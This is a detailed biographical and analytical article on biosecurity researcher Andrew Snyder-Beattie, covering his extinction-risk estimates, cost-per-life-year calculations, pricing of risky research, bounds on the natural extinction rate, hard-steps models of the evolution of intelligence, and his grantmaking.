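# Andrew Snyder-Beattie on extinction risk, biological catastrophe and AI

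## Career and early papers on the value of preventing catastrophe (to 2018)

Andrew Snyder-Beattie is a researcher and grantmaker in biosecurity, which aims to prevent and contain disease outbreaks, whether they begin in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. He focuses on biological catastrophes that could end civilisation or humanity. He leads the biosecurity and pandemic preparedness programme at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, where he directs more than $200 million in grants.

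Before that he worked at a personalised medicine start-up and then, according to his earlier biography at Open Philanthropy, spent five years at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. He started there as a programme manager and became director of research. He was director by 6 December 2017, when he spoke in Geneva at a side event of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The institute's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017) is the programme for that event. He also has a doctorate in zoology from Oxford.

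Most of his colleagues in Oxford worked on artificial intelligence. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he explained why he chose biosecurity instead. He said the field already had a large professional community, but very few of its members thought about worst-case outcomes, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for them. He also thought the problem was tractable, and that AI was at most about ten times more important. To illustrate this, he used a 30% chance of extinction from AI and a 1% to 3% chance from biology. Those figures make extinction from AI 10 to 30 times as likely, so his case depends heavily on neglect and tractability.

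Three terms recur throughout his work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. Global catastrophic biological risk is a wider category, which Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) define in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* as a biological event of tremendous scale that could severely damage civilisation and perhaps jeopardise its long-term survival. *For the Good of the Globe* quotes a definition that also requires the disaster to exceed what governments and the private sector can together control. Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability, is used to compare such events with ordinary ones. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people carries an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

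### Why deliberate action changes the risk

Snyder-Beattie published three papers on these questions in the journal *Health Security* in 2017, two of them with Piers Millett, a colleague at the institute. According to Conn (2017), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, Snyder-Beattie and Millett's *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* mainly argues that the vast majority of global catastrophic biological risk comes from human action rather than nature, and that new technology could increase the human share.

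The companion paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), explains the biological reasoning more fully. To kill everyone, a natural disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance and every countermeasure. Evolution tends to make this less likely, because greater virulence often reduces transmission. Disease has driven some amphibians to extinction, but among mammals the paper cites only one case, a rat on Christmas Island. Disease has also brought human populations close to extinction. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after contact with European diseases.

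Each dangerous trait exists somewhere in nature. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and the 1918 influenza reached nearly every human community. No known disease combines these extremes, and there is little selective pressure for one to do so. This makes extinction by natural disease unlikely, but the same constraint would not apply to someone who wanted to design a pathogen that combined them. Laboratory research had already altered several such traits.

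In most years of the twentieth century, at least one state ran an offensive biological weapons programme, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon capable of ending humanity. They worried that deterrence could give states a reason to build one. They also wrote that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had sought biological weapons in order to cause extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), saying that the cult never aimed to destroy humanity and that the research record makes this clear. Both sides agree that the cult lacked the capability to cause extinction.

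### Three estimates of extinction risk

There is no historical record of human extinction, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability in three different ways. They called the results first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

The simplest source was an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The paper uses these figures as the ends of its range, 0.0005 to 0.02 extinctions per century. The low end therefore refers to natural disease, although the paper is about weapons, and the respondents had no training in calibrating such judgements.

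Another estimate uses a study of gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which did the study for the US government, put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to existential catastrophe, which gives a yearly risk of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. They admitted that the one-in-10,000 figure was "somewhat arbitrary".

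For the remaining estimate they used a power law, a statistical pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Earlier research had found this pattern in terrorism and war. For attacks with chemical or biological weapons, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is roughly *x*⁻⁰·⁵, or one divided by the square root of *x*. For 5 billion deaths, that chance is 0.000014. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. A similar calculation for war gives 5 × 10⁻⁷, using an exponent of 0.41 and assuming a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths and a 10% chance that extinction follows.

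This is a very long extrapolation. The war data cover 97 conflicts between 1820 and 1997, none of which killed close to 5 billion people, and the pattern may not hold so far beyond the observations. Small changes in the exponent also matter a great deal at that distance. Using 0.6 for terrorism instead of 0.5 would cut the probability about ninefold. The formula also treats every attack as killing at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that the paper takes from Gryphon's report, the American anthrax letters of 2001, had associated deaths.

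Thorstad judges that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their numbers. He points out that many of them are orders of magnitude below the 1% to 3.3% that leading effective altruists (members of a movement that seeks the most beneficial uses of money and time) estimate for this century. He also notes that the Gryphon report modelled no outbreak with more than 80 million deaths. A reader of his post replied that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than today, and that no present data could show this.

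The paper includes a version of that reply. Its models are based on history, so they leave out what its authors regarded as the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They added that uncertainty about a very low estimate is not reassuring, because the true figure has much more room to be higher than lower. That is a fair reason to keep studying the problem, but it does not show which of the estimates, if any, is close to the true figure, and the highest is more than 12,000 times the lowest.

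### The cost of a life-year

To compare extinction with smaller threats, Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost of saving one year of human life:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the money spent, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years that each event would destroy and R the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of what it would cost over a century to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had suggested that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. For R, they kept 20% for small attacks but used only 1% for extinction, because an attacker seeking extinction would probably design around medical defences.

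The result depends mostly on L. The paper assumes that humanity would otherwise continue at 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. The total is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, which the paper rounds down to 10¹⁶.

The terrorism estimate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ a century. Multiplying the figure per century by 10¹⁶ life-years and by 1% gives 14 billion expected life-years saved, so the $250 billion programme costs about $18 per life-year. Judged on the attacks that the paper classes as disasters (one per century, with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and 50 years lost per death), the same programme costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year.

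The figure of $18 per life-year depends on counting future generations. Counting only the 7 billion people alive in 2017, at 50 years each, raises it to roughly $510,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tested this dependence with a discount rate, which shrinks a benefit for every year that passes before it arrives. At 5% a year, the survey estimate gives $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, which still compares well with the $100,000 that rich countries often accept in health care. The laboratory and power-law estimates range from $190,000 to $16 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that ordinary health spending is better value at those figures, but maintain that extinction-level risks are still a better target than small attacks within a biosecurity budget. This last claim is doubtful for the laboratory estimate, whose upper end is higher than the undiscounted range for disasters.

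Their advice was more modest than the headline figures. They wanted research into the size of the risk before anyone committed large sums. They also wanted diagnostics and treatments that each work against many pathogens, cheap contingency plans for extreme pandemics, and more staff for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose support unit had three people and cost less than $1 million a year.

### How long a future to count

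The most detailed attack on this calculation concerns L. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the paper ignores background risk, meaning here every other existential danger that humanity faces. Preventing a biological catastrophe this century secures a million years only if nothing else ends humanity in the meantime. Suppose the total existential risk is *r* in every century, of which *b* is biological. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years in a century, and humanity can expect to last roughly 1/*r* centuries. Cutting biological risk by 1% in the present century alone therefore adds:

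10¹² × 0.01*b* / *r* life-years

If *b* is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the background risk *r* is 20%, close to what some prominent writers on existential risk believe, the gain is 7 million life-years. The cost per life-year then rises from $18 to about $35,000. If *r* is 1%, it is $1,800. Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per life-year, based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for the best global health programmes, and almost all his corrected figures are higher than that.

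| Estimate | Extinctions per century (N) | Original cost per life-year | With 5% discount rate | Thorstad's formula, *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power law | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

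(Thorstad prints $1,000 where the table has $10,000, because he copies the survey's low figure as 0.005; his formula gives $10,000 for the original 0.0005.)

He also notes that N and L are not independent, since a riskier future holds fewer people. If the survey's 2% extinction risk recurred every century, humanity could expect to last about 50 more centuries, and the life-years at stake would be about 1/200 of the number the paper assumes. The paper's expected future of 10¹⁶ life-years implies a total extinction risk of only about one in 10,000 per century.

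The paper's population assumption is another weak point. Thorstad cites demographic projections in which fertility settles below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Even if 30 billion people each lived a hundred years, the total would be 3 × 10¹² life-years, less than 1/3,000 of the paper's figure.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, defended the original assumptions in the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He thought it reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk stays high for ever. He argued that uncertainty raises the average. The nautilus has survived for 500 million years, and a 1-in-400 chance of matching it would by itself add more than a million years to humanity's expected lifespan. He found the point about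 N and L more interesting than the three named mistakes. He also accepted that one might distrust expected values that come mostly from such unlikely outcomes. A later reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues similarly that if there is a 1% chance that people try to fill the future with as many lives as possible, the demographic objection lowers the expected value only a hundredfold.

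The disagreement is about whether existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there, which neither biology nor the history of attacks can settle. If it does, getting through this century is worth nearly as much as the 2017 paper supposed. Otherwise, the value shrinks towards the benefit for people alive now and their near descendants, which may still be large.

Another objection accepts that preventing extinction is enormously valuable but denies that it is unique in this. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden argue that smaller shocks to population can also change how many people ever live. On this view, preventing extinction may be as valuable as its advocates claim and still not be the best use of money.

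### Putting a price on dangerous research

Snyder-Beattie's paper with Sebastian Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt is about whether funders should pay for useful experiments that might start a pandemic, a decision they face every year. A dispute over research published in 2012 prompted the paper. The researchers had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals through the air. The US government paused funding for such research and commissioned the Gryphon report, which quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only qualitatively.

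Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, considered it unavoidable that the risks of research are easier to quantify than its benefits. A laboratory pandemic requires a known chain of events, and analysts can estimate the probability of each link, but nobody can list in advance what basic research might discover. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed estimating only the risk, converting it into money and adding that sum to the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then weigh scientific promise against cost, as they already do.

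In a hypothetical example, a laboratory requests $1 million for a project that assessors estimate has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak with 100,000 deaths. At $5 million per life, the outbreak would cause a loss of $500 billion, so the expected loss is $500,000 and the project's full price is $1.5 million. Redesigning the work to make an outbreak ten times less likely would lower the price to $1.05 million, which gives the researchers, who know the experiment best, a reason to make it safer.

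At present the public bears that cost. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England in 2007 through badly maintained drains, prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and consumers paid more for food.

A state body could set the price and collect it as a charge. Alternatively, the law could make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance, and the premium would then be the price. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, which gives them a motive for accuracy that a government assessor lacks. But insurance works poorly for misuse. If terrorists drew on a published paper, a court would struggle to decide how much its authors owed. The Gryphon report had rated deliberate misuse at least as serious as accidents.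 A central charge covers misuse without a trial, though it is more open to political pressure. Under either scheme, laboratories might hide accidents to keep their costs down, so Farquhar and colleagues suggested that recent accident reports should not raise the price.

Requiring insurance does not work for the largest losses, because neither a university nor the biggest reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, could pay for a global pandemic. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that the law would have to cap liability. In the invented example, a cap of $10 billion would reduce the fair premium from $500,000 to $10,000, and the public would again bear 98% of the expected loss. The American nuclear industry has had this problem since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Its operators must buy private insurance and jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond it, but they need not set that money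 aside beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues suggested raising the cap with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens, and leaving the most extreme risks to regulators.

A central assessor has no such ceiling, but would have to decide whether to include extinction in the price. By Millett and Snyder-Beattie's method, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is an expected loss of 10,000 life-years. Valuing each life-year at $100,000 would add $1 billion to the grant.

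## How likely nature is to end humanity (2019–2021)

In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued from biology that a natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high the background extinction rate could plausibly be. This is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from all natural causes combined. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss any that nobody has discovered, so they worked from how long humans have already survived, which reflects every natural hazard, known or not.

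### From a record of survival to a bound

Fossils suggest that a constant risk describes the extinction of many groups of species fairly well. If humanity's yearly rate is μ, the probability of surviving for t years is:

e^(−μt)

When t is known and μ is not, statisticians call this the likelihood of μ. It measures how well a given rate predicts the survival that actually happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each rate with a near-zero one, 10⁻⁸ a year, which predicts survival almost perfectly. The ratio between the two is the relative likelihood. To find the rate with a relative likelihood of p, set e^(−μt) equal to p and solve:

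μ = −ln(p) / t

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so t is roughly 200,000 years. For p = 0.1, μ is 2.30 / 200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. For p = one in a million, μ is 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. A record twice as long would halve both bounds.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate with relative likelihood 0.1 | Rate with relative likelihood one in a million |
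|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that the record is a tenth as probable if the rate is 1 in 87,000 as it is if the rate is near zero. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 87,000. That chance also depends on a prior, a judgement of how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record. Someone who started out 99% sure that the rate was 1 in 87,000, and 1% sure that it was near zero, would still be 91% sure of the higher rate after seeing the record. Someone who started out equally sure of a rate of 1 in 14,000 would end up giving it a chance of only about 1 in 10,000.

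More even-handed priors give smaller probabilities. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. If every order of magnitude between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ is equally plausible, the chance is about 0.6%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues specify no prior, so they go slightly beyond their calculation when they call it "likely" that the rate is below 1 in 87,000. Only an extreme prior would make a rate above 1 in 14,000 plausible.

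The 2-million-year record is weaker evidence than its length suggests. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several species of *Homo* have died out. Every living species also has an unbroken line of ancestors back to the origin of life, so tracing that line further back always gives a longer record, even if the species along it were prone to extinction.

### What survivors can observe

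Only a species that has survived can do this calculation. If a species needs 200,000 years to learn to date its own fossils, any species that dates them will find a record at least that long, even if most species like it die out sooner. This bias, called an observation selection effect, arises because people can observe only histories that produced observers.

To measure the bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered only histories in which observers arise before extinction, and tried four models of how observers arise. In the simplest, it takes a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, with a constant yearly rate θ. In the second, the rate of that event increases over time, perhaps because the population grows. In the third, several chance events must happen in sequence, and in the fourth, observers always take a fixed time τ to arise.

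For the simplest model, the corrected likelihood is:

((θ + μ) / θ) e^(−μt) − (μ / θ) e^(−(μ + θ)t)

If observers arise quickly, this is almost the original e^(−μt). If they arise extremely slowly, it approaches (1 + μt) e^(−μt). The extra factor, 1 + μt, grows much more slowly than the exponential shrinks, so the correction is small. The rate with a relative likelihood of 0.1 rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the rate at one in a million rises from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The bounds stay within a factor of two even if observers would typically take more than 20 billion years to appear.

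The bias is limited because species that face a high risk of extinction produce observers early or not at all. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and that observers typically take a million years to appear. The few species that produce observers will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their own record will be short. A 200,000-year record is therefore evidence against a high extinction rate.

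The fixed-time model removes this protection because observers cannot appear before τ. Its likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so the years before τ provide no evidence about the extinction rate. If τ is 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of evidence remain, and the rate with a relative likelihood of 0.1 is about 1 in 2,200 per year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this fixed-time model as implausible. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 a year and observers take exactly 200,000 years to appear. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (They print 1 in 200 million, but the correction strengthens their point.) If the chance of science developing within 10,000 years were even one in a million, histories with early observers would outnumber the long ones by more than a hundred to one. The model therefore works only if early science is even less likely than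 surviving 200,000 years at that extinction rate.

Models that come close to a fixed time have the same problem. The multi-step model needs 16 steps to make a 200,000-year record typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, and the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues support the possibility of earlier development by noting that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the pace of cultural change varied a great deal, although dating fossils takes far more knowledge than making art and stone blades.

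### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

The idea that survival distorts the record of past catastrophes is older. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing, because they judge it from past frequency. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already illustrated the effect with a simple model. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the histories that no one could observe bias such estimates.

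A made-up case shows where they differ. A planet has had ten giant eruptions in a million years, each with an even chance of ending life there. Dividing events by time gives one eruption every 100,000 years. If the calculation considers only planets where life survived, the estimated rate doubles to one every 50,000 years, because survivors tend to have had fewer eruptions than average. But survival is also evidence, because a planet with twice as many eruptions was much less likely to have any life left. Including that evidence cancels the adjustment exactly.

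The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers under a blue sky are an unrepresentative sample of all possible histories, but the colour gives them no information about the risk beyond what is in the historical record. If this is right, the 2019 bounds need no correction, and even if it is wrong, the correction is small unless observers take a nearly fixed time to appear.

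### Checking the bound against other evidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked at evidence that depends less on human survival. Estimates from mammal fossils go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both sets of estimates imply annual extinction risks well below 1 in 87,000. The highest mammal estimate exceeds the strictest bound, 1 in 870,000, but humans may be safer than most mammals because they are numerous, widespread and eat many kinds of food.

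The worst known natural disasters are rarer still. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Large volcanic eruptions are the exception. One estimate has eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happening every 17,000 years. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that this exceeds even their most cautious bound, but it is slightly below 1 in 14,000 a year.)

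Such eruptions probably do not threaten extinction. The largest of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most great apes show no population crash at the time either. If humans had survived Toba only by luck, other species should show more damage.

### Where natural risk ends

The bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, had already objected to treating the near absence of past biological catastrophes as proof that they are rare. He argued that this ignores selection biases in historical data and how the causes of the risk change. For example, a disease that would once have stayed in one region could spread worldwide through modern travel.

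Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this limit but draw a partial conclusion from the bounds. Anyone who believes natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious bound allows, or 870 times using the strictest. Most of the risk would then come from human activity. The calculation attributes the added risk to people, but it does not rule out that travel and crowding have added that much. It also concerns only extinction. Humanity's record of survival would be the same even if many pandemics had each killed a tenth of all people.

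They admit that their broader conclusion, that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, is more speculative. They use John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound. But 1962 was exceptional, and if no other year between 1945 and 2019 had carried any risk, the average annual risk would be about 1 in 220,000, below both bounds from the 200,000-year record.

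An upper bound on natural risk isn't enough to settle this comparison, because human-made risk might also be low. Apart from the survey, the 2017 estimates for biological attacks and laboratory accidents were no higher than 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, well below 1 in 87,000. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports Ord's own estimates, which are much further apart. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 0.01% for natural pandemics and 3% for engineered ones. The natural figure is just under the strictest bound of 0.012% a century, but there is no record of survival to check the engineered figure against. Snyder-Beattie has since gone further and put technology's share of biological extinction risk above 99%.

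### Why intelligence arrived so late

His next paper applied the same statistical reasoning to the evolution of intelligent life, which also matters for extinction because of an idea called the Great Filter. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson identified nine steps between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across space. If no such civilisation is visible, at least one step may be extremely difficult. Humanity has already been lucky if a difficult step is in the past, but if all the past steps were easy, the difficulty may lie ahead, perhaps in a disaster that usually destroys civilisations like this one.

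The argument for difficult steps in the past comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed a coincidence in 1983. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. There is no obvious reason for evolution and the ageing of a star to take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, it should have appeared early on Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do probably produce it late, shortly before they become uninhabitable. Because it appeared late on Earth, Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

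In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned this into a Bayesian calculation, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them on the evidence. They used four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and intelligence. They left out multicellular life because it has evolved more than 40 times and so cannot be very improbable.

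In their main example, life became possible 4.2 billion years ago and appeared 3.8 billion years ago. Eukaryotes followed 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago and intelligence near the present. The Earth stays habitable for a total of 5.2 billion years. Each transition has an unknown expected waiting time βᵢ after the previous one. A transition that took tᵢ years contributes (1/βᵢ) e^(−tᵢ/βᵢ) to the likelihood. They then divide the product by the probability that all the transitions happen while the Earth is habitable, because otherwise nobody would be there to date them.

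Because of that division, as the waiting times for n transitions grow, the corrected likelihood approaches not zero but n!/Lⁿ, where L is the length of the habitable period. On the rare planets where all n transitions happen in time, their dates are spread over the whole period, much as they are on Earth. Earth's dates can therefore rule out very short waiting times, but they fit waiting times of a trillion years about as well as a trillion trillion.

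Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a prior in which every order of magnitude between about five minutes and 10¹⁹ years was equally plausible for each transition. The table gives the probability, before and after the update, that intelligent life arises on a planet like Earth.

| Transitions included | Prior weight on a chance above 1% | Weight on a chance above 1% after the update | Weight on a chance below 1 in 10²⁴ after the update |
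|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 32% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 70% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 89% |

A chance of 1 in 10²⁴ would mean roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe. This result depends heavily on the prior. With three transitions, the prior puts 73% of the weight on a chance below 1% even before the data are considered, and the data cannot be used to distinguish long waiting times from extremely long ones.

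Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore calculated how far the prior would have to change. In the three-transition model, it would have to exclude waiting times longer than 40 billion years to put even 10% of its weight on a better than 10% chance of intelligent life. They consider this limit unreasonable because a transition might require a rare combination of many parts. A protein chain of 300 units, for instance, has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, far too many for random search. This example shows that enormous waiting times are possible, but not how likely it is that any of these transitions needed one.

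### Why the same correction has different effects

Both papers handle selection by dividing by the probability that observers arise. In the 2019 paper's simplest model, this changed the bounds by less than a factor of two, because even survivors would see evidence of a high extinction rate in how young their species was. A very difficult transition leaves no such evidence, since observers on the planets where it happened see the late and scattered dates that the fossil record shows.

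The 2021 result is therefore much more sensitive to how one reasons from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, existing is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This would multiply the odds of a universe with 10 billion civilisations, relative to one with 10, by a billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the assumption reverses their result and favours short waiting times. They set it aside because it would also make it practically certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers observe. The same assumption would tighten the 2019 bounds, since high extinction rates leave fewer observers.

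*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) contains a related objection. Carter assigned life on Earth a probability of 1 whether the origin of life is easy or hard, so its existence is not evidence for either. Treating known facts as certain in this way would prevent old evidence from ever supporting a theory, which is a familiar problem in the philosophy of science. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) attributes the objection to Whitmire, who would ask how probable life on Earth was before it appeared. Its existence would then favour an easy origin. The disagreement is about whether this approach is legitimate for a fact that must be true for anyone to ask the question.

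### The challenge to hard steps

The model also assumes that each transition could happen at any time after the previous one. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue that the environment may have caused the delays instead. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Eukaryotes and animals also needed oxygen, which was almost absent for the first half of that history.

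Mills and colleagues also question whether a transition that seems to have happened only once was improbable. Other lineages may have made it and died out without a trace, or the first to succeed may have taken the available resources and prevented any repeat. One amoeba acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of algae and plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody would recognise them as a second case. Mills and colleagues claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

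Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this. When they assumed that land vertebrates and then intelligence could not evolve until oxygen had risen, short waiting times became more plausible, but over 60% of the weight stayed on a chance of intelligent life below one in a trillion. That test did not cover delays to the earlier transitions. Mills and colleagues' proposal resembles the fixed-time model on a scale of billions of years. It does not affect the 2019 bounds, because oxygen cannot explain a delay in the last 200,000 years.

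A later paper, *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022), made it harder to use timing as evidence in either direction. It extended the model to include disasters that undo a transition. In histories that lead to observers, vulnerable life must reach a more resilient stage before the next disaster, so several improbable steps can occur close together. Researchers had assumed that such clusters contained mostly easy steps. If they can contain hard ones, there may have been more hard steps than anyone had counted, and a rapid series of transitions is no longer good evidence against the model.

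In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) accounts for both chance and environmental delay. He notes that the oxygen came from photosynthesis, which may itself have been unlikely to evolve. He allows about 1.5 billion years for photosynthesis and eukaryotes to change the planet, which reduces his best estimate from four hard steps to two or three, including the emergence of humans.

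Watson also describes how astronomers might decide between the two accounts. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost no other planet should have an atmosphere like Earth's. If there were no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop one, given enough time. Oxygen alone would be weak evidence because it can form without life, so he recommends looking for gases such as methane alongside it.

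## Funding biosecurity and planning physical defences (2019–2025)

Snyder-Beattie wrote his master's thesis on the Great Filter, and he later called it one of the "very silly things" he did early in his career. He told 80,000 Hours that he had assumed smarter people were already solving the problem and would use whatever he added. At Open Philanthropy he had to decide what to fund, and he thinks his team's research is better because it directly informs those decisions.

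### The grant programme

The programme made $30 million of biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of over $1 billion for 2025, so biosecurity received at most 6.5%. AI safety received more than five times as much that year.

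Open Philanthropy lists grants of $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks for fellowships, policy work and running costs, and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises the US government. SecureBio, a non-profit, received $3.43 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in sewage. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records another $4 million over three years for the non-profit's general costs. The University of Pretoria received $754,525 to study far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills microbes and may be safe to use in occupied rooms.

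Few of these grants begin with an application. Snyder-Beattie said his team often does the first 5% of a project itself to understand it, then looks for someone to lead the rest. In August 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that most of the budget went to prevention, including DNA synthesis screening (in which makers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers) and safeguards on AI models. He thought physical defences might use much more money later.

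### The 2022 project list

Many of the ideas behind those defences appear in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, which Snyder-Beattie published in 2022 with Ethan Alley, a biotechnology entrepreneur. They listed six areas: a centre for early detection, better protective equipment, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other treatments), a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, sterilisation technology, and refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe. They thought most of the projects could each cut current catastrophic biological risk by about 1% or more, but they had not investigated the details thoroughly.

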